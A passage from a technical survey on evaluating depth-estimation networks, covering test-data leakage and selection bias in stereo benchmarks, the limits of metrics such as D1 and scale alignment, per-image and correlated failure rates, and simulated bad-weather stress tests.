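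Test data from a separate domain can still share content with the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe a standard dataset whose six domains are the same 1,000 handwritten digits rotated by six different angles. A network tested on one angle has already trained on the same digits at the other five. They considered this a leak of test data, so they gave each angle its own digits.

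| Split by | New in the test set | Often shared with the training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame | Viewpoint | Place, objects, camera, lighting |
| Recording | The particular drive or pass | Camera, and sometimes the place |
| Scene, place or patient | Place and objects | Camera or renderer, method of labelling |
| Whole dataset | Camera, place, method of labelling | Anything the two datasets happen to have in common |

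### The size of the held-out part

Real stereo datasets with accurate labels are small, and developers want most of the pairs for training. In their fine-tuning experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues used the customary KITTI split, which holds out 14 pairs from the 2012 edition and 20 from the 2015 edition and leaves 360 for training. They also held out 15 pairs from two Booster scenes, two pairs from Middlebury and three from ETH3D. The fall in KITTI 2012 error from 7.00% to 1.94% after fine-tuning was therefore measured on 14 pairs.

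Their results also show how unrepresentative such small sets can be. They list errors for the same SceneFlow-trained IGEV-Stereo weights on the validation pairs and on what is evidently each full public set:

| Dataset | Validation pairs | Error on these | Full public set | Error on this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI 2012 | 14 | 7.00% | 194 | 5.13% |
| KITTI 2015 | 20 | 5.37% | 200 | 6.04% |
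| Booster | 15 | 19.49% | 228 | 17.62% |
| Middlebury | 2 | 5.03% | 15 | 7.06% |
| ETH3D | 3 | 3.09% | 27 | 3.61% |

The error on the validation pairs is 36% higher than on the full set for KITTI 2012 and 29% lower for Middlebury. The network does worse on KITTI 2012 than on KITTI 2015 on the validation pairs, but better on the full sets. This kind of variation could easily explain a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two networks, but a drop from 7.00% to 1.94% on the same 14 pairs is too large for it to explain.

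Lin and colleagues had even fewer pairs for some datasets. To test their network on real images, they trained it separately on the public part of each benchmark and held out a tenth, which came to 19 pairs for KITTI 2012, 20 for KITTI 2015, three for ETH3D and five for Middlebury. The same pairs also decided when training stopped. On KITTI and Middlebury, training ran for up to 300 passes through the data (epochs) and ended early if the held-out score had not improved for 50. They then reported the best version's score on those pairs. (For ETH3D they fine-tuned for only one epoch, which left little to choose from.)

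Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results "selection-biased upper bounds", meaning that the network's real performance is probably no better than reported and may be worse. Its error on the 20 KITTI 2015 pairs is 2.20%, slightly below the 2.32% that the older PSMNet gets on the official test set, but they decline to call this an improvement.

The rendered tree dataset was large enough for separate validation and test sets of 552 pairs each. The average error was 1.315 pixels on the validation set, which was used to choose the final version of the network, and 1.308 pixels on the test set, so the choice had no visible effect on the score. This comparison can't show how the network does on new trees, since both sets contain trees from the training set.

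A small validation set can also lead researchers to choose a worse network. In *Synthetic Data as Validation*, Hu, Yuille and Zhou (2023) trained a network on 25 CT scans to outline liver tumours and used five more scans to choose among the versions saved during training. The version that did best on those five could do poorly on scans from other hospitals. They proposed validating on scans of healthy livers with artificial tumours added, which can be generated in whatever number and variety is needed. A network trained and validated with artificial tumours scored 35.4% for overlap with the true outlines on other hospitals' scans, compared with 31.1% for one that used only real tumours. But the training data changed too, so better selection may account for only part of the gain.

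### Why the best of twenty looks too good

Take k networks that all have the same true error R, and measure each on its own random sample of test images. Network i scores R + eᵢ, where eᵢ is a chance error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the standard error of the test. A developer who picks the lowest score is picking the luckiest eᵢ. If these chance errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is on average

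R − cₖσ, with c₂ = 0.56, c₅ = 1.16, c₂₀ = 1.87 and c₁₀₀ = 2.51.

Suppose 20 networks each fail on 5% of images, and a developer tests each one on a different set of 200 images. The standard error of each measured failure rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate on average, so the winning network will typically show a failure rate between 2% and 2.5%, half the true rate or less.

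In practice, developers nearly always test all the candidates on the same images, which reduces the bias. If the test set happens to contain few glass doors, every network benefits, so this doesn't affect which one is chosen. Only chance error that differs between networks affects the choice. If the chance errors of any two networks have correlation ρ, the bias becomes cₖσ√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best of 20 looks only 0.6 standard errors too good. Versions of one network saved a few epochs apart make nearly the same mistakes, which may be why selection had no visible effect in the 552 pairs of rendered trees.

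The winner's score still includes the luck that all the candidates share. If the test images are easier than those the network will process in use, every candidate scores too high by a similar amount, and comparing the candidates doesn't reveal this.

Chance differences between training runs can mislead in the same way. To test whether three added modules improved their network, Lin and colleagues trained all eight combinations of them. The best combination had an average error of 1.736 pixels, apparently a small improvement on the 1.749 pixels without any modules. When they retrained the version without modules, its error was 1.740 pixels. The remaining difference of 0.004 pixels is smaller than the 0.009 between the two runs of the same design, and they concluded that the modules did not improve accuracy. By contrast, much longer training reduced the error of the version with all three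 modules from 1.752 to 1.315 pixels.

A separate test set, used only once, removes this bias from the final score. It must be large enough to give a useful measurement by itself, which is hard when the whole public part of ETH3D has 27 pairs.

### Three rules for choosing a model

When a model is meant for a new domain, researchers must also decide where the validation images should come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this in image classification, with networks trained on several domains and tested on a new one. They argue that choosing a model is itself a learning problem, and that every way of choosing rests on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They consider a training method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

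They compared three such rules. The table gives the average accuracy on the new domain for ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training images, and for the best of eight methods designed for new domains.

| Rule | How it chooses | What it assumes | Ordinary training | Best special method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation on the training domains | Best score on held-out images from all the training domains | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
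| Leave one domain out | Trains repeatedly, each time without one training domain, and scores on the missing one; then retrains the best settings on all of them | Old and new domains are draws from one population of domains | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Validation on the test domain | Best score on labelled images from the new domain | Such images are available before deployment | 68.9% | 69.4% |

For a stereo network, validation on the training domains could mean training on SceneFlow and choosing the model that scores best on a held-out part of it. Leave-one-domain-out validation could mean training on KITTI and Middlebury and choosing the model that scores best on ETH3D. Anyone who picks the model with the best KITTI score and then reports that score is validating on the test domain.

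Earlier papers had claimed clear gains for the special methods, but they used different networks, settings and selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested all nine methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, with 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. No special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the selection rules.

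The rule for selecting a model could affect accuracy far more than the choice of training method. In the Colored MNIST dataset, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. With validation on the training domains, invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to make networks ignore such unstable cues, reached 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training reached 52.0%. With validation on the test domain, the figures were 70.2% and 58.5%. A paper that tuned both methods on the test domain could have reported an advantage of almost 12 points for invariant risk minimisation, which someone without labels from that domain could not obtain.

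Colored MNIST also accounts for about four-fifths of the average gap between validating on the training domains and leaving one domain out. The study is therefore weak evidence against leaving a domain out when the domains differ mainly in appearance and camera, as they do in most stereo work. For a network that will be used in new places, validating on the training domain can favor a much worse model, as it did with IGEV-Stereo. Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same with another network, CFNet. Its ordinary fine-tuned version was 0.08 percentage points ahead of the DKT version on KITTI, but had an error of 29.94% on ETH3D, compared with 6.16% for the DKT version.

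Choosing settings by validation on the test domain raised the accuracy of ordinary training by about two points. The chosen settings suited the new domain better, and the gain was not just luck in picking the best of 20, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them on a fifth of each domain's images and measured accuracy on the rest. An engineer who has labelled images from the place of deployment should use some of them to choose settings. But the resulting score is evidence about that place only, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a measure of how well a method works in unknown domains.

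### Using several test domains

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspect that test data influence the choice of model even when researchers follow the rules. For instance, someone who knows which settings worked on a benchmark last year can search only near those settings this year. Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several new domains together, because settings that happen to suit one domain will seldom suit all of them.

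To check this, they measured how much accuracy a developer gains by choosing a model on the test data instead of on held-out training data. They trained on three domains of a dataset and tested on the other three. When one model had to be chosen for all three test domains instead of one for each, the gain fell from 1.26 to 0.72 percentage points on one half of the NICO++ dataset and from 0.49 to 0.10 on the other. On a second dataset, DomainNet, it fell by 35% and 38%. Choosing one model for several test domains therefore reduces the leak from the test data but doesn't eliminate it. It is also closer to real use, since a car has to drive through every district with one set of weights.

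### Choosing the training data by benchmark

Developers who train on rendered images can choose the data as well as the network. Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025) studied this choice in *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* Their program generates furnished rooms and adds floating objects. They changed one property of the scenes at a time, rendered 5,000 stereo pairs for each setting and trained RAFT-Stereo from scratch on each set. Then they tested every network, without fine-tuning, on Middlebury, ETH3D, KITTI and Booster. The main comparison covers 13 settings.

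Adding 10 to 30 floating objects to each room, though unrealistic, cut the network's error on half-resolution Middlebury from 12.52% of pixels to 6.60%. Realism also helped, since removing the furniture raised the error to 8.35%. Other choices helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. Making all the floating objects chairs lowered the Middlebury error to 5.29% but raised the KITTI 2015 error from 5.11% to 7.02%. Using only metal and glass objects improved results on Booster's shiny scenes but worsened them on ETH3D.

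The distance between the two virtual cameras made the largest difference of all:

| Camera spacing | Middlebury (full) | Middlebury (half) | ETH3D | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–10 cm | 32.47% | 9.60% | 2.89% | 5.13% | 6.64% | 17.03% |
| 20–30 cm | 9.75% | 7.01% | 14.05% | 3.94% | 5.37% | 8.96% |
| 4–40 cm | 9.19% | 6.60% | 3.92% | 4.05% | 5.11% | 10.60% |

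The formula d = fB/Z explains most of this pattern. Cameras that sit close together produce small disparities, like those in ETH3D, while full-resolution Middlebury has very large ones. Halving the resolution of the Middlebury images halves their disparities and reduces the error of the network trained with narrow spacing from 32.47% to 9.60%. A developer who validated on ETH3D alone would choose the narrow spacing and get about a third of the pixels wrong on full-resolution Middlebury. One who validated on Booster alone would choose a spacing of 20–30 cm and get 14.05% of the pixels wrong on ETH3D.

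Yan and colleagues then combined the best settings and scene types in a dataset of 163,396 pairs and tested it as training data on the same benchmarks. DLNR, another stereo network, had 28% lower error on half-resolution Middlebury and 25% lower error on Booster when trained on this dataset than when trained on 600,000 pairs from four older ones. Choosing the settings on the benchmarks used for the final scores is validation on the test domains in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's terms, even though the results still count as zero-shot.

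Yan and colleagues have a good defence. They chose settings for breadth, which is close to what Yu and colleagues recommend, and often gave up a better score on a single benchmark to do so. The 4–40 cm spacing, for instance, comes second on ETH3D, KITTI 2012 and Booster. They also tested DLNR on other Middlebury scenes and 200 random pairs from DrivingStereo, none of which they had used for tuning. Training on their dataset instead of the four older ones reduced the error from 16.25% to 12.61% on the Middlebury scenes (a 22% reduction) and from 2.74% to 1.89% on DrivingStereo (31%). The dataset's advantage did not shrink on this data, as it should have if it came mainly from fitting the tuning benchmarks.

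However, the check covers fewer conditions than it may seem to. The extra Middlebury scenes come from the same benchmark as those used for tuning, and DrivingStereo shows roads, as KITTI does. The check is good evidence for other furnished rooms and daytime streets.

A held-out part of this dataset would leave out hard cases, as with FoundationStereo's cleaned dataset. Yan and colleagues rendered 1,000 extra images to find which objects and materials caused the largest errors, then removed the worst from the generator, including cacti, racks with very small holes, and the most transparent and most mirror-like versions of glass and metal.

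Stereo researchers commonly use the same benchmarks to design a network and to report its final results. *Lite Any Stereo V2* compares network components, ways of filtering labels, teacher networks and extra training data on KITTI 2012, KITTI 2015, ETH3D and Middlebury. Its zero-shot results for the medium-sized network on those four benchmarks come from the configuration that these comparisons selected. The developers again favoured performance across the benchmarks over the best result on one. Using three teacher networks instead of one lowered the error on ETH3D from 2.59% to 2.10% but raised it on Middlebury from 5.47% to 7.53%, so they kept one. Many of the alternatives differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point on KITTI, so choosing among them probably biases the KITTI results only slightly. Nobody can calculate the bias exactly, because papers rarely list everything their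 developers tried.

### Real photographs inside a synthetic-only network

A stereo network trained only on rendered image pairs may still contain a part that learned from real photographs, because developers usually take the backbone, the part that computes image features, from a model already trained for another task. *Lite Any Stereo V2* uses a backbone trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FoundationStereo and several other recent networks use Depth Anything features.

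To show that a test scene is new to such a network, someone would have to check the images used to train every component, including any teacher network that supplied labels. If the list of those images is public, a search can find exact copies of the test images, but finding a different photograph of the same street is much harder.

Yu and colleagues showed in image classification that pretraining can account for much of a good score on a "new" domain. They adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet by retraining either the whole network or only its last layer. Retraining the whole network makes more use of the training domains and should normally work better. But on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on new domains, compared with 65.5% for retraining the whole network. The effect was strongest where the test images resembled ImageNet's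 photographs. For sketches, which look nothing like those photographs, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for retraining the whole network.

The ranking of methods changed when Yu and colleagues switched to a backbone pretrained without category labels and, where the dataset allowed it, to two test domains at a time. One method rose from seventh place to second, and another fell from third to eighth. ImageNet's labels are categories, not distances, so an ImageNet backbone can't have learned the true depth of a test scene, but it can still have learned features that suit similar images. How much this lowers the errors of stereo networks on the usual benchmarks is unknown.

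The effect is easiest to see when the overlap is known. Croco-Stereo trained on Middlebury, ETH3D and Booster, among other datasets, before its developers released it. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured its errors alongside those of CFNet, which had trained only on SceneFlow:

| Network | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croco-Stereo | 2.62% | 0.13% | 12.21% | 18.16% |
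| CFNet | 15.77% | 5.48% | 5.71% | 4.84% |

Croco-Stereo does far better than CFNet on Middlebury and ETH3D, which it had trained on, but its error is two to four times as high as CFNet's on KITTI, which was new to both. The Middlebury and ETH3D results would mislead a reader who did not know what Croco-Stereo had trained on. Zhang, Li and colleagues warn that its results on datasets it had trained on do not measure generalisation, and they left it out of their Booster experiments because it had trained on the validation scenes.

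Partial overlap is harder to judge. *Lite Any Stereo V2* trains on 174,000 DrivingStereo images labeled by FoundationStereo and holds out that dataset's 2,000 bad- and good-weather images for testing. Its most accurate network gets 7.44% of pixels wrong on the test images, while FoundationStereo gets 10.71% wrong. The paper credits its training method, but familiarity with DrivingStereo's cameras and roads may have contributed. Developers can rule out this kind of overlap by fixing all the network's weights and then recording new test images in places that no public dataset covers.

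## What benchmark scores count and what they leave out

Benchmarks score a depth map by comparing the estimate with the truth at every labelled pixel and averaging the results. The choice of comparison determines which mistakes count, and the average does not show where they are. This is true even when the test images come from entirely new places.

### Five common measures

Stereo benchmarks usually compare the network's estimated disparity d̂ᵢ with the true disparity dᵢ at each pixel i, over N labelled pixels. Monocular benchmarks compare the predicted distance pᵢ with the true distance gᵢ.

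- End-point error: (1/N) Σ |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ|, in pixels.
- Bad-pixel rate at threshold τ: the share of pixels with |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ| > τ.
- D1: the share of pixels with |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ| > 3 px and also |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ| > 0.05 dᵢ.
- Absolute relative error: (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|/gᵢ.
- Delta-1 accuracy (δ₁): the share of pixels with max(pᵢ/gᵢ, gᵢ/pᵢ) < 1.25, meaning that the estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth.

Average end-point error is 1 px both when 100 pixels are each off by 1 px and when 99 are perfect and one is off by 100 px. A bad-pixel rate distinguishes these cases but ignores how far an error exceeds the threshold. At each pixel, absolute relative error is at most 1 if the depth estimate is too short but has no upper limit if it is too long.

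D1 is lenient at long range because KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* requires an estimate to meet only one of the two limits. With the camera used earlier (fB = 388.8), a point 50 m away has a disparity of 7.78 px. If the network places it at 80 m, the estimated disparity is 4.86 px. The error of 2.92 px is 37.5% of the true disparity, but D1 counts the pixel as correct because the error is below 3 px.

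A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 64 m to stop. If the obstacle were reported at 80 m, the braking function would calculate a 16 m margin even though the car was already too close to stop in time.

The measures can also disagree about which of two mistakes is worse:

| Measure | 50 m reported as 80 m | 5 m reported as 6 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-point error | 2.9 px | 13.0 px |
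| D1 | correct | wrong |
| Absolute relative error | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| δ₁ | wrong | correct |

The 5% test matters only for disparities above 60 px, which for this camera means points nearer than 6.5 m. Farther away, the 3 px tolerance covers a rapidly growing range of distances. An estimate of up to 23.6 m counts as correct under D1 for a point at 20 m, as does an estimate of up to about 440 m for a point at 100 m. Beyond 130 m, even an estimated disparity of zero passes, which corresponds to an infinite distance.

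A fixed tolerance in pixels is reasonable for comparing matching algorithms, since they estimate disparity. For a vehicle, the error has to be broken down by distance. *DrivingStereo* proposed this in 2019, with a curve of the error at each range and a separate measure for each type of object, because overall end-point error and D1 do not show how error varies with distance or object type.

### From pixels to obstacles

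A braking function needs the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path, and it matters whether an error makes that distance too long or too short. A landing function must determine the height above the ground and whether the landing area is flat and clear. Averaging the error over all pixels gives the tall wall of a building far more weight than a small obstacle in the road.

A child 1.1 m tall and 0.35 m wide, standing 30 m from the camera, covers about 26 × 8 pixels, or 0.05% of a KITTI image. If the labels are equally dense everywhere, missing the child completely adds about 0.0002 percentage points to a network's error over 200 images, and the leaderboard shows only two decimal places.

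KITTI lists errors on foreground objects separately. In December 2026, the top entry in its scene-flow table had a stereo error of 2.66% on the foreground and 1.12% on the background. The overall error was 1.37%, close to the background figure because about five-sixths of the labelled pixels are background.

KITTI also differs from real use in how it handles missing estimates. If a method leaves pixels blank, KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2012* fills them by simple interpolation from the background before scoring. Leaving an uncertain pixel blank therefore earns no credit, even though a vehicle could slow down where it has no reliable distance.

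Large local errors are common on some surfaces. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve monocular networks on scenes with mirrors, where the glass would stop a robot. The networks placed the glass farther away than it was in 36.9% of the frames. On photographs of screens and printed pictures, the error was larger inside the marked panel than outside it in 33.4% of the images. A whole-image average would combine the errors from both regions.

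Some robotics researchers measure the distance to the nearest obstacle directly. *LookOut* (2025), which predicts how a person will walk through a scene, takes the smallest estimated depth among pixels labelled "person" as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. It then counts how often the predicted path stays at least 15, 25 or 35 cm from obstacles. This is closer to what a robot needs, but a single stray pixel can set the minimum, and *LookOut* calls its score a rough proxy for avoiding collisions.

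### How scale alignment removes an error

Many monocular networks give only relative depth, so researchers adjust each depth map to the true one before they score it. In its simplest form, this scale alignment works as follows:

1. At every labelled pixel, divide the true distance by the predicted one, giving gᵢ/pᵢ.
2. Take the median of these ratios as the scale factor s*.
3. Multiply the whole predicted depth map by s*.
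4. Compute δ₁ or the relative error from the adjusted map.

Suppose three points are 10, 20 and 40 m away and the network reports 5, 10 and 20 m. All three ratios of true to reported distance are 2, so s* = 2 and the adjusted distances are correct. The network gets a perfect score even though every distance it reported was half the true value. In general, if pᵢ = c·gᵢ for some constant c, then s* = 1/c and the constant cancels, so the aligned score is the same for any such c. A vehicle cannot make this correction by itself, because step 1 uses the true distances.

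Some evaluations also fit an offset, often to inverse depth (1/distance), which removes more kinds of error from the score. If the network adds 0.05 to every inverse depth in the example, it outputs 6.7, 10 and 13.3 m for the three points. Alignment then subtracts the 0.05, and the score is perfect.

This happens with real networks too. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, ran a recent monocular network, MoGe-3, on 652 KITTI images with and without giving it the camera's focal length. Without the focal length, its distances were typically about 20% too short:

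| MoGe-3 on KITTI | δ₁ without alignment | δ₁ after alignment | Images failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without focal length | 0.553 | 0.981 | 43.1% |
| With focal length | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.3% |

An image counts as a failure here if its δ₁ without alignment is below 0.5. A developer choosing by the aligned score would pick the version that fails on 43.1% of the images. MoGe-3's own paper reports a δ₁ of 0.851 for the version without focal length. MoGe-3's developers confirmed the discrepancy and recommend using the released model's results, as Jiang and colleagues did.

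An aligned score also depends on how the scale is fitted. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *BenchDepth*, showed that a few large errors can shift the scale of the whole image under the usual least-squares fit, which favours smooth depth maps over sharp ones. Jiang and colleagues use the median because it stays stable if fewer than half the pixels are badly wrong. On one driving image, where the laser scanner had recorded some false points close to the car, the same prediction had an aligned δ₁ of 0.66 with the median and 0.02 with another common fitting method.

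Alignment is appropriate for testing whether a network has the shape of the scene right, or when another instrument will supply the scale. Stereo networks do not need it, because the baseline fixes the scale. But if the car's stored value for the baseline is wrong, every distance is wrong by the same factor, and D1 does not show the error because it compares disparities.

### Counting failed images

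Jiang and colleagues scored each image as a pass or fail instead of averaging over pixels. An image fails if fewer than half of its labelled pixels have a predicted distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, without alignment. They tested 11 monocular architectures on 4,406 images from seven datasets of everyday scenes. Seven of the architectures can run with or without the camera's intrinsics (its focal length and related settings) and were tested both ways. The other four need the intrinsics, so there were 18 evaluations in total.

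The best result was MoGe-3 with intrinsics, which failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over the seven datasets with equal weight. The worst was Depth Pro without intrinsics, at 44.0%. The results for MoGe-3 with intrinsics show how little the average δ₁ says about failures:

| Dataset | Images | Mean δ₁ | δ₁ after alignment | Images failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYUv2 (rooms) | 654 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.8% |
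| KITTI (driving) | 652 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.3% |
| ETH3D (buildings and terrain) | 454 | 0.927 | 0.986 | 5.5% |
| iBims-1 (indoor) | 100 | 0.927 | 0.967 | 4.0% |
| DDAD (driving) | 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 1.9% |
| DIODE (indoor and outdoor) | 771 | 0.816 | 0.937 | 15.2% |
| HAMMER (tabletops) | 775 | 0.705 | 0.991 | 26.3% |

The network has almost the same mean δ₁ on KITTI and ETH3D, but it fails on about 2 images of KITTI and 25 of ETH3D. On KITTI, the scale is nearly always right, and errors in shape make a few pixels wrong in most images. On ETH3D, the shapes are more accurate but the scale varies more from image to image, and when the scale is off by more than a factor of 1.25, nearly every pixel in the image is wrong.

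Scale caused most failures in the other evaluations as well. Of the 15,085 failures across the 18 evaluations, 78.8% had intact shape, meaning that δ₁ after alignment was at least 0.9. Multiplying the depth map by the ideal factor turned 98.3% of all failures into passes. The definition of failure partly explains this figure, since a scale error of more than 25% fails the whole image, while a shape error has to affect half the pixels.

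Jiang and colleagues also checked whether scale errors were consistent, because one fixed correction can remove a consistent error. On DIODE, the network Metric3D-v2 placed nearly everything too far away by a factor of about 1.5. It failed on 99.9% of the images, yet its δ₁ after alignment was 0.984. A single constant, measured once, would correct most of this error. MoGe-2 had almost no average bias on the same dataset but still failed on 19.1% of the images, because it overestimated some distances and underestimated others, which no single constant can correct.

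With camera intrinsics, five of the 11 architectures failed on none of KITTI's 652 driving images, which supports held-out testing within a familiar domain with a known camera. But on DDAD, another driving dataset, only 52% of the failures were pure scale errors. The hardest images showed open ground, where a few rows of pixels can cover distances from 8 to 113 m. The networks got the change in distance across those rows wrong, and a single known length would not correct that error.

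Five of the 11 architectures had DDAD in their training data, so it is not a zero-shot test for them. Four of those five are also among the five with no failures on KITTI, and familiarity with driving scenes may have helped. The overlap does not explain the main results. Without DDAD, the best failure rate is 8.7% instead of 7.7%, and the ideal scale correction still turns 98.3% of failures into passes. Jiang and colleagues checked for overlap only by dataset name, so they could have missed similar or duplicate images elsewhere in the training data.

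The 7.7% is based on how many pixels in an image are badly wrong, regardless of what they show, so it doesn't estimate how often a vehicle would be in danger. An image passes if 49% of its pixels are badly wrong, even if those pixels show a pedestrian, and it can fail because of a distant wall that doesn't matter. The count also depends on the cut-off. The 18 evaluations have 12,767 failures at a δ₁ limit of 0.3 and 18,805 at 0.7. Most are pure scale failures at both limits.

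Weighting the seven datasets equally does not match any particular use, and HAMMER and DIODE account for more than three-quarters of MoGe-3's average. HAMMER contains only seven recorded scenes and DIODE only six, so their images are far from independent, and the 95% interval for the 7.7% runs from 4.4% to 11.3%. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the datasets' ground-truth distances were correct.

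### When several networks fail together

A developer might run two different networks and compare their answers, expecting them to rarely be wrong at the same time. If each fails on a share p of images and the failures are independent, both fail on p² of the images, which is 0.64% when p is 8%. If the failures have a correlation φ, the share becomes p² + φp(1 − p). Jiang and colleagues measured an average φ of 0.23 between pairs of architectures within HAMMER's scenes. With that φ and the same p, both networks fail on 2.3% of images, between three and four times as many as if the failures were independent.

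With intrinsics, at least six of the 11 architectures failed on 387 images, nearly all from HAMMER and DIODE. These images make up 7.3% of the data (with equal weight for each dataset) but account for 38% to 46% of the δ₁ error of the six best models. Selecting images by the networks' own failures could alone explain this concentration of error, so Jiang and colleagues used five architectures to pick 212 difficult HAMMER images and tested other architectures on them. DA3METRIC, which is not closely related to any of the five, failed on 91% of those images and on 9% of the rest.

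The networks also tended to be wrong in the same direction. In 99.5% of the failures on HAMMER's shared-failure images, the network overestimated the distance. If two networks both place a table twice as far away as it is, their estimates match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and a majority vote picks the wrong distance.

Missing size cues explain part of this. A robot arm recorded most HAMMER scenes twice along the same path, once with objects on the table and once without. Averaged over the 11 architectures, the failure rate was 49% for the empty table and 30% for the same views with objects. Printed patterns may have a different effect. Four other recordings show boards covered with posters, and all 11 networks underestimated the distance in all four, typically by a factor of about 2. The recordings with and without posters followed different camera paths, so they do not prove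 that the posters were the cause.

The networks may also share weaknesses because they have parts in common. Ten of the 11 use DINOv2 or DINOv3 image encoders, and four use the same code to compute the final geometry. When Jiang and colleagues grouped related architectures into six families and counted each family once, 206 of the 218 shared failures on HAMMER remained, but only 95 of the 157 on DIODE did.

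For all but 13 of the 4,406 images, at least one of the 18 evaluations succeeded, which is some evidence in favour of redundancy. But someone would need the true distance to know which network was right. MA-DepthMap, for example, was right on 154 of the 165 HAMMER images that at least nine architectures failed. It was also the only one that tended to underestimate distances on HAMMER, so its bias happened to cancel the error the others made.

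No KITTI image caused six or more architectures to fail, so these results do not show that networks share failures on ordinary roads. However, they show that multiplying two networks' failure rates in a safety argument is unjustified without first measuring how often both fail on the same images. A second source of scale, such as a stereo baseline or a laser scanner, addresses the most common failure more directly than a second monocular network does.

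### Proposed replacements

Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, tested the measures instead of the networks. They damaged the true depth maps of 95 rendered scenes in six ways, for example by making smooth surfaces bumpy, blurring the edges of objects or moving one object relative to the background. If A(x) and B(x) are the values of two measures after damage of strength x, the ratio A′(0)/B′(0) is the sensitivity of A to slight damage relative to that of B. They also asked people to judge whether the damaged maps were correct.

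The common measures hardly changed when a smooth surface became bumpy, although people noticed. This matters for a landing function, which has to distinguish flat ground from rough ground. Wu and colleagues proposed a new measure based on the angles between surfaces, and a weighted combination of measures that matches human judgement better. They do not claim human judgement is the right standard for every use, and they think a single ideal measure probably does not exist. Their ratio uses the slope at x = 0, so it describes the response to small errors, but large errors are more likely to cause collisions.

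Li and colleagues avoided alignment by giving each network's depth map to another system and measuring how much it helped. They tested eight monocular networks on five tasks, including stereo matching, 3D reconstruction and answering questions about a scene. For stereo, they added each depth map to the inputs of IGEV-Stereo and trained the combination on SceneFlow. The relative version of Depth Anything V2 lowered the error on ETH3D from 3.58% to 3.19%, while UniDepth raised it to 3.82%. Rankings varied by task, with MoGe second for stereo matching but seventh for filling in sparse depth measurements.

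Depth Anything V2, the network that did best overall, used relative depth, which does not give the distance in metres from a car to an obstacle. The second system can learn to correct the scale, or get it from other inputs, so its result does not show whether the original distances were right.

*Depth2Pose* (2026) scores a network's depth predictions without measured depth, so it can be used where laser scanning is difficult, such as in dense vegetation. It matches points between two photographs of a scene, combines them with the network's predicted depth at those points and calculates how the camera moved. The closer the result is to a reference calculated from many photographs, the better the score. The paper's new dataset has 1,942 images of 24 scenes with statues or plants.

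On four standard datasets, networks with a high δ₁ usually scored well on camera motion too. The ranking changed on the new scenes. MoGe-2 scored highest on the standard datasets, at 82.7, but scored 72.9 on vegetation. A version of Depth Anything 3 that ranked second to last on the standard datasets scored 75.0 on vegetation.

The method cannot detect a wrong overall scale, because two photographs do not determine how far the camera moved. It also leaves out regions without matched points, such as mirrors and blank walls. In these tests, calculating the camera's motion without depth estimates gave better results than using any network's estimates, so the score measures how much a depth map harms the calculation more than how much it helps.

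Tests of the complete robot include the effects of errors in scale. In *MonoMPC* (2025), a robot with one camera and standard navigation software often collided or got stuck because the estimated positions of obstacles were offset from the real ones by an amount that kept changing. A planner trained to allow for these errors had up to seven times fewer collisions with the same kind of depth estimates. *Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Monocular Visual-Inertial Rescaling for Autonomous Aerial Navigation* (2025) used motion sensors to convert a drone's depth maps to metres, then counted collisions and goals reached in a simulated sewer. The drone did almost as well with estimated depth as with perfect depth. It flew at no more than 2 m/s, and the planner treated it as having a radius of 1 m to absorb errors in the depth maps. The same network could give a different result with a faster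 drone or a smaller assumed radius.

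## Tests with simulated and real bad weather, noise and blur

Most published scores come from benchmarks that contain little bad weather. Recording real fog and rain with accurate distance measurements is slow and expensive, so researchers usually add simulated weather to clean images.

### How a stress test is built

A typical stress test has four steps:

1. Take a benchmark with known disparities and measure the network's error on it.
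2. Alter the images with one corruption, such as rain, fog, noise or blur, at a set strength.
3. Run the same network on the altered images without retraining it.
4. Report the change for each corruption and strength.

Adding fog to a picture doesn't move anything in the scene, so the original labels remain correct. Each corrupted image can also be compared with its clean original, so any difference in the results comes from the corruption. Real recordings rarely have labels this reliable or a matching clean image.

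Many tests use the Common Corruptions, a set of image effects that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for image classification. Each effect has strengths from 1 to 5. These strengths have no physical unit, so an engineer can't match "fog, strength 3" to an operational design domain that allows driving when visibility is at least 100 m.

A physical model of fog avoids this problem. If an object at distance D has brightness I, the sky has brightness L and the visibility is V, the camera records

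I·t + L·(1 − t), where t = 20^(−D/V).

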